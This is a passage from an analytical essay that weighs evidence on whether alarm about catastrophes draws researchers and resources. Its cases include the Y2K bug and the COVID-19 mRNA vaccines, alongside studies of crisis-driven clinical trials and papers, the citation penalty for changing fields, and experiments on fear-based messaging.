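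The Commerce Department estimated that the American government and businesses spent about $100 billion on repairs. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) also cites a journalist's guess of $500 billion for the whole world. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, puts spending by private organisations at $200 billion. Pinker's figure of $100 billion worldwide is almost certainly too low, since the United States alone seems to have spent that much. All these figures are rough, partly because many organisations bought new machines they would have needed in a few years anyway.

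Fixing the bug required no new discoveries, but programmers, some of whom came out of retirement, had to search through old code line by line. The warnings mattered because the programmers did not control the budgets. Martyn Thomas's *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) describes a British survey of May 1995 in which 70% of computer managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of the problem. By 1997 most auditors had told their clients that they might not approve the accounts of a company that could not show its systems were safe, and boards started paying for the work. Thomas ran year-2000 services for Deloitte & Touche, so he had reason to think the work worthwhile, but he also reports that some suppliers forced customers to replace equipment that had never contained a clock.

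Very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. Pinker argues that programmers don't deserve the credit, because many countries and small businesses had made no preparations and had no problems either.

The economist John Quiggin had made the same case in much more detail in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He points to Italy, whose official committee first met in February 1999, and to eastern Europe, where governments did almost nothing. One consulting firm had estimated that 35% of all failures would occur in 1999, because many accounting systems work with future dates, and 55% in 2000. If so, the failures of 1999 were a good guide to what was coming, and no critical system had failed that year. Quiggin concludes that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait for faults and repair them as they appeared, which he calls "fix on failure". He had written sceptical newspaper articles in 1998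 and 1999, before the outcome was known.

Quiggin attributes the excessive spending on repairs to managers' incentives, and doesn't think the experts were simply dishonest. A manager who argued against the repairs would have gained little by being right and might have been sued if anything had broken. One who spent too much was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like success. An alarm can therefore draw far too much effort to a problem without anyone lying.

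However, the claim that the unprepared had no problems is too strong. The Senate Special Committee lists hundreds of reported faults, though it could not verify each one. A court in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. More than 15% of small businesses in France had trouble with their accounts, personnel or production systems, and an American spy satellite system failed for a time. Organisations had no reason to publicise their faults. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, thought that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*.

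Most of these faults were a nuisance, and people soon fixed them, as Quiggin said they would. In the worst British case, the computer kept producing believable answers, so at first nobody knew there was a fault to fix. The Gulf Times reports that a system serving nine hospitals began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000, and as a result gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The error came to light only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

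Defenders of the repairs also offer an explanation for why countries that prepared late did so well. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that repairing a line of business code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and that automated tools had cut this to a few cents by the end. Early starters had also found out which equipment was at risk, so latecomers could skip the rest. Multinational companies repaired their systems everywhere they operated. Many organisations set their clocks back, which put off the problem. Others had staff ready to work by hand. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) adds that poorer countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke.

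Quiggin replies that Italy was full of computers, and that if others could wait and copy the Americans, Australia should have done so too. That is a fair point about Australia, but it's unclear who would have developed the tools if every rich country had waited.

Late repairs seem to explain much of the difference in spending, but perhaps not all of it. After adjusting for how many automated systems each country had, the Cooperation Center found that Sweden spent 159 times as much as Bulgaria ($318 against $2 on its index). If the price of repairing a line of code fell from $1.50 to three cents, that would explain a factor of 50 at most, and only if Sweden did all its work early and Bulgaria did all its work late. The rest of the gap presumably reflects lower wages, hidden costs and much work that Bulgarians never did.

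Comparing countries' spending on the year-2000 bug with the failures they had can't show what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Suppose ten countries use the same billing program. One of them spends $10 million finding the program's faults, and the supplier then sends the corrected version to all ten. On 1 January 2000 every country is fine. Anyone who compared spending with failures would conclude that the $10 million had achieved nothing, although it had prevented ten breakdowns. The comparison shows only that a country could do little and still avoid failures while others did a lot.

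Comparing users of the same product is more informative. According to the Senate committee, some American shops that had not installed free upgrades to their credit-card software charged customers twice or could not settle their accounts at the end of the day. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped another upgrade lost access to its accounts. So the repairs did prevent failures, but these were well short of a catastrophe.

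The more frightening predictions, about chips inside machinery, were badly wrong. In late 1998 experts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. A year later, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, an early report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, had also expressed far less confidence in foreign countries than in the United States, but most of those countries had no serious trouble. The evidence supports repairing financial and medical systems and having staff on hand, but not much of the other work. No government seems to have worked out how much of the money was wasted, and Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?* suggests that everyone was a little embarrassed.

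### Vaccines for COVID-19

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. By December, Britain and the United States had authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, and the United States had authorised another from the American company Moderna. The fastest vaccine before these, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

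Both vaccines use messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the part of the cell that makes proteins. A vaccine of this kind delivers the instructions for one harmless piece of a virus, so that the body makes the piece and learns to recognise it. In 1990 American researchers showed that mice injected with messenger RNA would make the protein it coded for. But the RNA also provoked inflammation and broke down quickly, and most scientists lost interest.

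Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted to use RNA to treat disease. She could not get grants for it, and in 1995 the university demoted her. She later teamed up with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who hoped to make a vaccine against HIV. In 2005 they reported that swapping some of RNA's building blocks for slightly altered ones prevented most of the inflammation that RNA normally causes. Few people paid attention at the time, but the two won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2023. Other researchers spent years developing tiny fatty particles to carry RNA into cells. In 2018 regulators approved the first drug that used them, a treatment for a rare inherited disease.

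The vaccine designers also had to know which protein to make. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process, and the most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. While working on RSV, a common childhood infection, Barney Graham, at the US National Institutes of Health, and the structural biologist Jason McLellan had learned to hold a similar protein in its earlier shape. In 2017 they and their colleagues reported that two small changes would do the same for the spike of the virus that causes MERS, a deadly disease that appeared in 2012. Moderna and BioNTech both made the same changes to the spike of the COVID-19 virus.

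All this happened before anyone had heard of COVID-19, and some of it was done with very little money or recognition. It is the best evidence in these four cases for the view that alarm is unnecessary. A funder who used any of the usual proxies for talent to find the best researchers in 1995 would have passed over Karikó.

But some of the scientists had been responding to earlier threats. Weissman was trying to stop an epidemic, and Graham's group studied coronaviruses because earlier ones had killed people. The American military's research agency, which was worried about biological attack and new diseases, gave Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 to work on messenger RNA. BioNTech, by contrast, had mostly been trying to treat cancer. Some of the basic work came from curiosity or an interest in other diseases, and some from earlier warnings that the public had largely forgotten.

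The emergency then sped up development. Moderna gave its vaccine to the first volunteer in March 2020, about nine weeks after the sequence appeared. Companies normally run small trials, then larger ones, and build factories only if the results are good. This time they did many of these things at once, because governments took on much of the financial risk. The United States committed more than $10 billion to a programme called Operation Warp Speed. Moderna received close to $1 billion for development, plus about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer turned down American development money but accepted a $1.95 billion order before it knew whether its vaccine worked. BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government.

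Two large trials began in July 2020, one with about 30,000 volunteers and the other with about 44,000. Moderna's trial recruited many of its volunteers through clinics that the National Institutes of Health had organised to test HIV vaccines. The rapid spread of the virus that autumn also sped up the trials. A vaccine trial ends when enough volunteers have caught the disease, and with a rare infection that would have taken longer, however alarmed people were.

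Emergency money was not enough for CureVac, another German company. It had worked on messenger RNA since 2000 and used the same stabilised spike, and the German government invested €300 million in it. But its first vaccine used RNA without Karikó and Weissman's altered building blocks. In 2021 the company reported that the vaccine was only 48% effective, compared with about 95% for its rivals. CureVac tested its vaccine later, against newer variants, and used a lower dose, which may explain some of the gap, but many scientists still think the RNA was part of the problem. If they are right, the neglected 2005 paper that described the altered building blocks made more difference than hundreds of millions of euros.

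Many thousands of other scientists turned to COVID-19 that year, but these two vaccines depended mainly on people who already worked on RNA, viruses or clinical trials. The alarm seems to have done what Polanyi allowed that an emergency might do, which is to make people who already had the relevant knowledge suddenly agree on which problem to work on.

### Where alarm made a difference

In three of the four cases, the essential knowledge came from people who had started work before the public became alarmed. The year-2000 bug is the exception, because programmers already knew how to fix it. The warnings had their clearest effect on people who controlled money and rules. Company directors paid for repairs, and governments banned CFCs and ordered vaccines. Large numbers of engineers and industrial chemists did the work only after that. This is a good reason to sound an alarm, but it differs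 from the usual argument that high stakes attract the best researchers. Solomon is the closest example of such a researcher, and she was already in the field.

The people who made the discoveries differed in how frightened they were, so the pattern is not simply that calm people make discoveries and frightened people pay for them. Borlaug was frightened when he bred the wheat. Rowland and Molina began out of curiosity, then raised the alarm themselves. DuPont's chemists may not have been worried at all. The loudest alarm did not always bring the money either, since *The Population Bomb* appeared after India and Pakistan had bought their seed.

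These cases also all ended well, so they can't show how often alarm succeeds. HIV caused intense public alarm from the 1980s, and governments spent billions of dollars and attracted many excellent scientists, but by 2020 nobody had a vaccine that worked well enough to license. The virus mutates too fast and hides too well from the immune system. The research did produce drugs that keep infected people alive, and it set up the trial clinics that Moderna later used.

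It also seems to matter whether a warning gives people something to do. Rowland and Molina could name the chemicals governments should ban, and the year-2000 campaigners could tell a company which code to check and by what date. Ehrlich, by contrast, told his readers it was too late to prevent mass starvation. He did ask them to support population control, but even if that had worked perfectly, it would have done very little to feed people who were already hungry in 1968.

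## How many researchers move in a crisis, and how good their work is

The histories of famine, ozone, the year-2000 bug and the COVID-19 vaccines follow a few people whose work turned out to matter, while databases of papers and clinical trials cover the other researchers. The databases show that researchers can turn to a new threat quickly and in very large numbers, at least once it has begun to do harm. But the further researchers move from their earlier work, the less attention their papers tend to attract, though it is harder to tell whether those papers are also less useful.

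### Ten times more trials than expected

Drug research usually responds rather weakly to the size of a disease. Agarwal and Gaule (2022), in *What Drives Innovation?*, compared 75 diseases between 2015 and 2019. They measured research by the number of new clinical trials each year. For the size of the market they used the number of deaths from the disease, giving more weight to deaths in richer countries. Where the market was 1% larger, there were 0.43% more trials. This means that

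trials ∝ (market size)<sup>0.43</sup>

so a disease with ten times the market of another gets only about 2.7 times as many trials. Agarwal and Gaule suggest several possible reasons. Good ideas or skilled people may be scarce, managers may not want to bet too much on one disease, and governments may refuse to let a company charge a high price for a drug that everybody needs.

They then used this relation to predict the number of COVID-19 trials. In their middle scenario, 70% of the world's population eventually catches the virus and 0.5% of those infected die, about 27 million people. The relation predicts about 150 trials in 2020 for a disease of that size, but researchers started 1,433. Under other assumptions about the death rate and how strongly research responds to the market, the actual number was between 4 and 26 times the prediction. COVID-19 accounted for 13% of all new trials in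 March 2020 and close to half in April, then fell to about a quarter by December.

Alarm is an obvious explanation for the gap, but there are others. COVID-19 was new, so nobody had yet tried the obvious ideas, and new drugs didn't have to compete with an established one. Agarwal and Gaule could not test how much this mattered, because no other disease in their data was both new and comparably large. Hospitals also had plenty of suitable patients, which trials often lack. And the estimate of the market left out the cost of lockdowns, which gave governments a reason to pay for far more research than the number of deaths alone would suggest.

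Universities, hospitals and other public bodies started about 70% of the COVID-19 trials, compared with around 60% of all trials in 2019. Agarwal and Gaule think that altruism and the hope of a good reputation may have motivated researchers, along with public money. People who think the threat of catastrophe draws talent would expect roughly this. But Agarwal and Gaule infer these motives from the fact that market size can't explain the number of trials, and nobody asked the researchers. American and Chinese vaccine projects also moved faster than European ones, which they tentatively attribute to early government support.

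Most of the organisations that ran these trials were new to the subject. Only about 12% of COVID-19 trials came from organisations that had previously run a trial on respiratory infections. Those organisations were keener than others of the same size, and 20 percentage points more likely to start at least one COVID-19 trial, but there weren't enough of them to supply most of the effort. (A large hospital may of course employ excellent lung specialists who had never run such a trial.)

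Agarwal and Gaule did not assess the quality of the trials. They mention a model by Bryan, Lemus and Marshall in which a crisis leads researchers to do too much work on quick projects, such as testing existing drugs, and too little on slow ones, such as vaccines. Wasteful duplication can also raise the number of trials. If ten hospitals each test the same existing drug on 50 patients, that counts as ten trials, though doctors would probably learn more from a single trial with 500 patients.

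### A million and a half papers

Researchers' response to COVID-19 may have been exceptional, because the pandemic killed millions of people and closed much of the world. *Faster alone vs. further together* (Coles, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) looked more widely, at 25 crises since 2000, including Hurricane Katrina, the 2008 financial crisis, Brexit, the #MeToo movement and the release of ChatGPT. It found 1,537,284 publications by 3,262,152 researchers in total, counting the three years after each crisis began.

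These totals are a poor guide to how many people changed direction. Coles and colleagues counted a paper as a response if it contained a suitable keyword in the title, the abstract or, where they could search it, the main text. A nursing lecturer who mentioned ChatGPT in one sentence about student essays would count, and so would an economist who had studied bank failures for twenty years and carried on in 2008. The method also misses researchers who advised a government or treated patients but published nothing.

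The study is more informative about speed. Lone authors published about 100 days sooner than teams. Nearly all of the delay came with the first few co-authors. Teams of two to four took 96 days longer than lone authors, and teams of five to nine took only 12 days longer than teams of two to four. The two groups overlapped a great deal, though. The reported effect size implies that a randomly chosen solo paper would have come out before a randomly chosen team paper about 59% of the time.

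Papers by lone authors also received fewer citations, averaging 6 from other scholars, against 15 for teams of two to four and 25 for teams of five to nine. Teams may do better work, but Coles and colleagues point out that promising ideas may attract larger teams, or that a large team may have more friends to spread the word. A lone author may also be more likely to write a commentary, which takes less time than an experiment and gives others less to build on.

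Coles and colleagues tried thirteen predictors of speed. Ratings of how well the author's country was governed were the best, and team size ranked eleventh. The best predictor of citations was the corresponding author's h-index, a measure of how often other researchers had cited that person's work. So the researchers cited most in a crisis tended to be those who were already cited often, as we would expect if either ability or fame carries over to new problems.

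The way Coles and colleagues chose their crises limits what their study can show about alarm. They needed a start date to measure speed and a distinctive name to find papers, so they picked crises that became widely known quite suddenly and left out climate change, which developed gradually. Most of the 25 crises were events that people could already see, while most warnings of catastrophe are about something gradual or something that has not happened yet. Scientists who quickly start work on an epidemic in their own city may still ignore a good forecast of the next one.

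Coles and colleagues also checked that each keyword's use had grown sharply around the date of the crisis. This was sensible for a study of speed, but a crisis that researchers ignored would probably not have made the list, so the study can't show how often crises attract research.

### Slow disasters and the market for seeds

Studies of farming cover some of the slower disasters that Coles and colleagues had to leave out. Moscona (2025), in *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, examines the Dust Bowl, which stripped soil from the American Plains in the 1930s. He combined erosion maps with records of where farmers grew each crop and what inventors developed for it. After the disaster, inventors shifted their work strongly and persistently towards the crops that had suffered most. For those crops, they put more effort into biological, chemical and planting technologies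 that could reduce the damage.

The inventions also seem to have worked. Where farmers were in a better position to benefit from them, erosion did less harm to land values and farm revenue. The study is unusually useful because it measures whether the response reduced the damage, while counts of trials and papers measure only effort.

Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry found a similar pattern with extreme heat. Since the mid-twentieth century, American crop breeders and inventors have shifted towards the crops that rising temperatures threaten most. They were responding to decades of climate change rather than to a single event.

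But these people could have been responding to higher prices, without any alarm about the future of the Plains. If drought kills ordinary seed, farmers will pay seed companies more for seed that survives, and a poor harvest may raise the price of whatever farmers manage to grow. Fear and demand both rose in the 1930s, so the timing of the inventions can't separate their effects. It would help to compare crops that suffered equal losses but received different amounts of public attention.

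Rising incomes may also explain the growth of protective research. Clancy describes economic models, by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which people gain less from additional consumption as they get richer but still want very much to stay alive, so society gradually devotes more of its research to safety. Clancy notes that health's share of research spending has grown and that spending on alternative energy research has risen sharply, both of which fit the models. This evidence is correlational, and a campaigner could reasonably reply that rich countries took an interest in alternative energy partly because scientists had warned them about the climate.

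### The pivot penalty

Once researchers have moved, we can ask how their work compares with that of people who were already close to the subject. Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*, measured the distance with the journals that authors cite. They counted how often an author's earlier papers had cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two lists:

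pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** is the list of past counts and **b** is the list of new ones. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no journal in common.

Suppose there are only three journals. An author has cited the first three times, the second once and the third never, so **a** is (3, 1, 0). Her new paper cites the second and third journals once each, so **b** is (0, 1, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The lengths of the lists are √10 and √2, whose product is about 4.47. The similarity is 1/4.47, or 0.22, and the pivot is 0.78. The pivot would have been 1 if the new paper had cited only the third journal, and zero if it had cited the first journal six times and the second twice, the same proportions as in her earlier work.

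Hill and colleagues then looked at which papers were among the most cited 5%. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were in this group, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. If pivots made no difference, the share would be about 5% whatever the size of the pivot.

As a rough estimate, we can count only highly cited papers as output. A researcher from a distant field then produces about 0.3 times as much as one who was already close to the problem, well below the 0.5 in the invented example near the start. If 100 such newcomers joined a field of 100, they would raise its output by about 30%. But they would give up work in their old fields, where they produced highly cited papers at 3.4 times the rate they could manage in the new one. Their move would be worthwhile only if a success on the new problem was worth at least 3.4 successes on the old. In a pandemic it easily might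 be, since even a small chance of shortening the emergency could outweigh several good papers on a minor disease.

This calculation assumes that the same person would do well in their own area and badly in a new one, but the two percentages describe different papers, often by different people. Researchers whose work is going badly have more reason to switch areas, and they might have written few successful papers in any area. But Hill and colleagues also found a penalty after unexpected shocks pushed or pulled people into new areas, so weaker researchers gradually switching is unlikely to explain the whole penalty.

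They found some support for the idea that researchers who change fields leave behind expertise, reputation and professional contacts. It matters which of these losses is most important, because a chemist who lacks expertise in epidemics may make mistakes, while one who lacks only a reputation there may do excellent work that few epidemiologists read. In the second case, the penalty arises partly because epidemiologists overlook good work, which a funder or a well-connected co-author might be able to correct.

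The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) reviews a working paper by the same team. The anonymous evaluator praises the data but thinks the benefits of pivoting need more study, and suggests that differences in when rewards arrive, or changes in what journals prefer, might explain some of the pattern. The evaluator also questions measuring pivots by journals instead of fields. A heart specialist who began to study the effects of COVID-19 on the heart might keep citing the same general medical journals, and the formula would record almost no pivot even though she had taken up a new disease.

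### How COVID-19 papers could be popular and still show a penalty

Researchers who wrote about COVID-19 moved unusually far from their earlier research. Among papers published in 2020, the median pivot was 0.82 for those on COVID-19 and 0.60 for the rest. Yet COVID-19 papers received many citations on average, which may seem to contradict the pivot penalty.

Both can be true, because the subject and the distance have separate effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers receive these citations on average:

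| | Small pivot | Large pivot |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 paper | 40 | 20 |
| Other paper | 12 | 6 |

Suppose that, without a large pivot, a COVID-19 paper gets 40 citations and any other paper gets 12, and that a large pivot halves either number. If 80% of COVID-19 papers are large pivots but only 30% of other papers are, COVID-19 papers average 24 citations and the others about 10. Someone who compared only these averages would conclude that large pivots did authors no harm, even though they halved the citations of most COVID-19 papers.

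The same table shows why an ambitious researcher might move anyway. She gets 12 citations if she stays in her own subject and 20 if she makes a large pivot to COVID-19. The move is good for her career, even though a virologist who wrote about COVID-19 would have received twice as many citations. So the popularity of these papers is weak evidence that the alarm attracted talent, and the penalty is weak evidence that the newcomers should have stayed in their own subjects.

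The extra citations don't necessarily reflect extra value. When thousands of people start writing about a new disease at once, they all need earlier papers to cite, and in the first months there are very few, so a modest early paper can collect hundreds of citations. The attention may then draw in more researchers than the problem can use, since each newcomer considers her own 20 citations and has no reason to think about how little the subject needs another paper.

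### What citations miss when the aim is to end a crisis

Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, which in ordinary science is a reasonable, if crude, sign of progress. But in an emergency, the people who most need a result are often doctors, officials or engineers, who may act on it without publishing anything that cites it.

Coles and colleagues examined almost 28 million mentions of the papers they studied in scholarly work and about 115,000 in policy documents. Even papers by teams of five to nine authors averaged only one policy mention for every ten papers. Governments publish far fewer documents than scholars do, so a low number doesn't by itself show failure. But it does mean that a measure based on scholarly citations will reflect almost entirely what researchers found interesting.

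Averages are also misleading if a few results do most of the good. By the end of 2020 researchers had found that dexamethasone, an old and cheap steroid, moderately reduced deaths from COVID-19. A single finding like that could justify a large number of forgettable papers. Similarly, a hundred researchers trying unlikely approaches could be worthwhile if one succeeded, even though the other 99 papers would probably receive few citations and lower the group's average. Hill and colleagues partly address this by counting highly cited papers instead of taking an average. They find fewer of those among large pivots, so there is no sign that the newcomers made up for many failures with a few big successes, at least as measured by citations.

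Citations also tend to undervalue speed. If an infection doubles every week, a rough but correct answer in March can save more lives than a thorough one in June. A lone author who published 100 days sooner might have been more useful than a team with four times the citations. But a wrong answer can also do more harm in March than in June, and it may collect many citations from people correcting it.

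The citation penalty still deserves some weight. Readers and referees have limited time, patients can join only so many trials, and a weak paper uses up some of each. If people who know little about a disease are less likely to see which experiments are worth doing, their citations will be lower because their work is less useful. Reviewers who knew what each paper had contributed to treatment or prevention could check how well citations track usefulness, but this would take much longer than downloading citation counts.

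### Do beginners escape the penalty?

The young physicists who joined the hydrogen bomb project had less to give up than older physicists did. For the same reason, people who become alarmed about a threat at the start of their careers might avoid much of the pivot penalty.

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at one large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to change subject from their last degree. The team measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words in published abstracts, so their results aren't on the same scale as Hill and colleagues'.

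Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades and were less likely to be admitted than people with similar records who applied to the same programme in the same year. The average move reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points from a baseline of 15%, a relative drop of 5.3%. A drop of 0.06 points in an applicant's grade average, on a four-point scale, had about the same effect. The penalty appeared to be much smaller for applicants who had a referee working in the new subject, but the difference was not statistically significant with the team's main measure.

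Those who enrolled took longer to finish. At any given time, the average student who had changed subject was graduating at a rate 10.7% lower than one who had not. They may have had to catch up on basic material, or more of them may have dropped out. Yet Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference in how many papers the students published or how often those papers were cited. Students who had moved further from their original subject were also no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited fifth of their year.

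This finding is more encouraging for newcomers than the results for established researchers, but it may overstate how well newcomers do. Admissions committees had turned most applicants away, and if they chose only the most promising people from other subjects, those people might do as well as everyone else despite a real disadvantage. Xiang and colleagues also matched students to publications by name and treated the 28% they could not find as having published nothing. Matching errors make a modest difference harder to detect. They do not claim that changing subject caused any of the results after enrolment.

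The students were not necessarily responding to a threat. A physicist who moves to sociology out of curiosity may learn faster or slower than one who moves to epidemiology out of fear. The delay that followed Sputnik would apply here too. A campaign aimed at undergraduates might be the cheapest way to avoid the pivot penalty if a danger is twenty years away, but if it is two years away, there is little choice except to recruit people who already have doctorates in other fields.

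### What happened to other research

A crisis can draw researchers away from diseases that still kill people. The two main studies of this shift in 2020 seem to disagree because they counted different things.

Agarwal and Gaule, who counted trials by start date, found that new trials for diseases other than COVID-19 fell by about 10% in the second and third quarters of 2020 and had recovered by the fourth. In a shorter summary of the research, they put the fall for the whole year at less than 2%. The total number of new trials, including those on COVID-19, rose by 38%. This suggests that the world had a lot of unused research capacity, and that work on COVID-19 displaced very little other research.

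Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research in the Life Sciences*, counted published papers on about 19,000 medical topics, giving more weight to papers in prominent journals. Output on topics closely related to COVID-19 rose by 85% relative to the rest. For a typical unrelated topic, total output fell by only about 3% between 2019 and 2020, but their estimates imply that papers on clinical trials fell by about a third and papers that acknowledged a grant fell by more than a quarter.

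Trials usually take years, so most of the papers missing from 2020 must have been about trials that began well before the pandemic. A trial of a cancer drug might have stopped because patients could not come to the hospital, or because its staff were needed on COVID-19 wards. The doctors who ran it might have had no time to write up the results. Or the best journals might have chosen articles on COVID-19 over their paper, which would reduce a count that gives those journals more weight. Some of the fall may also not be real, because the database adds some labels months late and Riccaboni and Verginer collected their data at the end of December.

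Researchers' alarm caused only part of this loss. A lockdown would have kept cancer patients out of hospitals even if no scientist had changed subject. The clearest sign that researchers diverted resources is that papers on topics related to COVID-19 relied disproportionately on grants awarded before 2020. Riccaboni and Verginer take this to mean that money intended for other research went to the pandemic. But those topics presumably included a good deal of virology, and a virologist who had won a grant in 2018 to study coronaviruses could study the new one without neglecting the work she had promised.

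## Experiments on fear, purpose and pressure

Counts of papers and clinical trials show how many researchers switched to a new problem in a crisis, but not whether they did so out of fear, for money or because the problem was interesting. Experimenters can separate these motives by randomly assigning people different messages or rewards. They have often done this with students, patients and job applicants, but hardly ever with researchers, so most of the evidence comes from people with very different jobs and choices.

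### Fear and the belief that one can do something

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to change what people do, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles on such messages, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with others who saw something less frightening.

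The frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the advice by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the frightening message would be more in line with the advice about 58% of the time. Fear backfired in some individual experiments, but not on average under any of the conditions the team examined.

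The messages worked better when they also encouraged self-efficacy, the belief that one can take the recommended action, or response-efficacy, the belief that the action will help. A leaflet about HIV, for example, might say that condoms are easy to use and that they greatly reduce the risk of infection. Messages with either kind of statement had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for messages with neither. For a researcher, the equivalent would be hearing that the problem has a possible solution and that someone with her training could contribute to it.

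The average effect was also 0.43 for messages recommending a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for those recommending a repeated action, such as regular exercise. This suggests that a warning might be better at getting a student to apply for a doctorate in a protective field than at keeping her in the field for thirty years. But the two figures come from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The same is true of the experiments with and without efficacy statements.

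Making a message more frightening seems to stop helping at some point. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high fear with moderate fear in 21 samples and found a difference of −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. This estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. Still, these experiments give little support for trying to recruit more people by replacing "serious danger" with "certain doom".

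It also matters whether people feel the threat applies to them. Messages that stressed both the severity of an outcome and the reader's own risk of suffering it clearly changed behaviour. Messages that stressed only severity may have had no effect on behaviour, as the confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.42, which includes zero. Human extinction is the most severe outcome possible, but a reader may not feel personally at risk from something that might happen in 2080.

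The average of 0.29 combines measures of behaviour with measures of attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found no difference in how many people went for a tetanus vaccination. Most of the samples in the larger analysis consisted of university students, and only 71 of the 248 experiments checked whether the message had frightened participants.

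### Why a small average effect could still matter

A warning about a specialised problem can work without persuading the average person. If it leads one extra student in a thousand to join a small field, the field may double in size.

A modest average effect can produce a large proportional increase in something rare. Suppose that people's willingness to enter a protective field follows a bell curve and that only the most willing 0.1% enter. If a warning raised everyone's willingness by 0.29 standard deviations, about 0.26% would enter, more than two and a half times as many. The same shift would raise public support for an idea only from 50% to about 61%.

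But this assumes that a message affects career decisions as much as it affects answers on a questionnaire, and that it affects the keenest people as much as everyone else. The keenest may already have heard the warning. Pursuing a career also takes much more effort than agreeing with a leaflet, and the largest climate experiment suggests that frightening messages are less effective when people have to make an effort.

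### More sharing, no more trees

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The team randomly assigned each person to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. One of the eleven was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. In another, people wrote a letter to a child who would read it in the future, and in a third, they learned how many scientists agreed that the climate was changing.

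Participants then reported their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a fact about diet and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could earn trees for a charity to plant if they searched up to eight pages of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The task was boring, but the team did eventually pay for the trees, 333,333 in total.

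The gloomy message raised people's stated willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten messages did. None of the eleven increased the number of pages people completed, which measured effortful action, and the gloomy message appeared to lower that number. The gloomy message also seemed to reduce support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change.

The fall in tree planting may have been due mostly to lack of time rather than despair. The messages that reduced it also took the longest, and people who had set aside a quarter of an hour for the survey had less time left for the number task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent on the message, five of the eleven messages appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy one was not among them. The adjustment was exploratory, and the time people spend on a message may reflect how much they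 care. About half of the participants also completed all eight pages of the task, so the experiment could not detect any extra effort they would have made.

The task was also very different from research. Nobody made a career or a reputation from it, or found it interesting, whereas a scientist frightened by a forecast may spend years on a problem she would have enjoyed anyway. The experiment is better evidence about volunteers than about recruits to a laboratory, but it shows that sharing can increase greatly without any increase in work.

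Experts may not know which warnings work either. In a related forecasting exercise on the American results, academics predicted changes in belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could accurately predict the effect on tree planting. People who design recruitment campaigns probably can't rely on their own sense of what will motivate researchers.

### What people who expect the end say they will do

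Pinker fears that constant warnings lead to fatalism, which he sums up as "eat, drink and be merry". His evidence is that most people who expect our way of life to end within a century agree that we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love.

That result comes from a survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which Randle and Eckersley reported in *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They asked how likely it was that our existing way of life would end, or that humans would be wiped out, in the next 100 years. They also asked whether people agreed with several statements about how to respond, and people could agree with as many as they liked.

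| Statement | Expect our way of life to end | Do not |
|---|---:|---:|
| The outlook for the world is grim, so we must concentrate on ourselves and our loved ones | 52% | 42% |
| We should enjoy the life we have now and not worry about the world's future | 33% | 35% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life to create a better future | 79% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement for a more peaceful, fair and sustainable world | 66% | 70% |

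Here, people "expect" the end of our way of life if they gave it at least a 50% chance. Pinker reported the majority correctly, but it was small, and 42% of the less worried people agreed with the same statement. The statement also begins with the claim that the future looks grim, which gives optimists a reason to reject it even if they look after only themselves. Some of the ten-point difference may therefore reflect pessimism.

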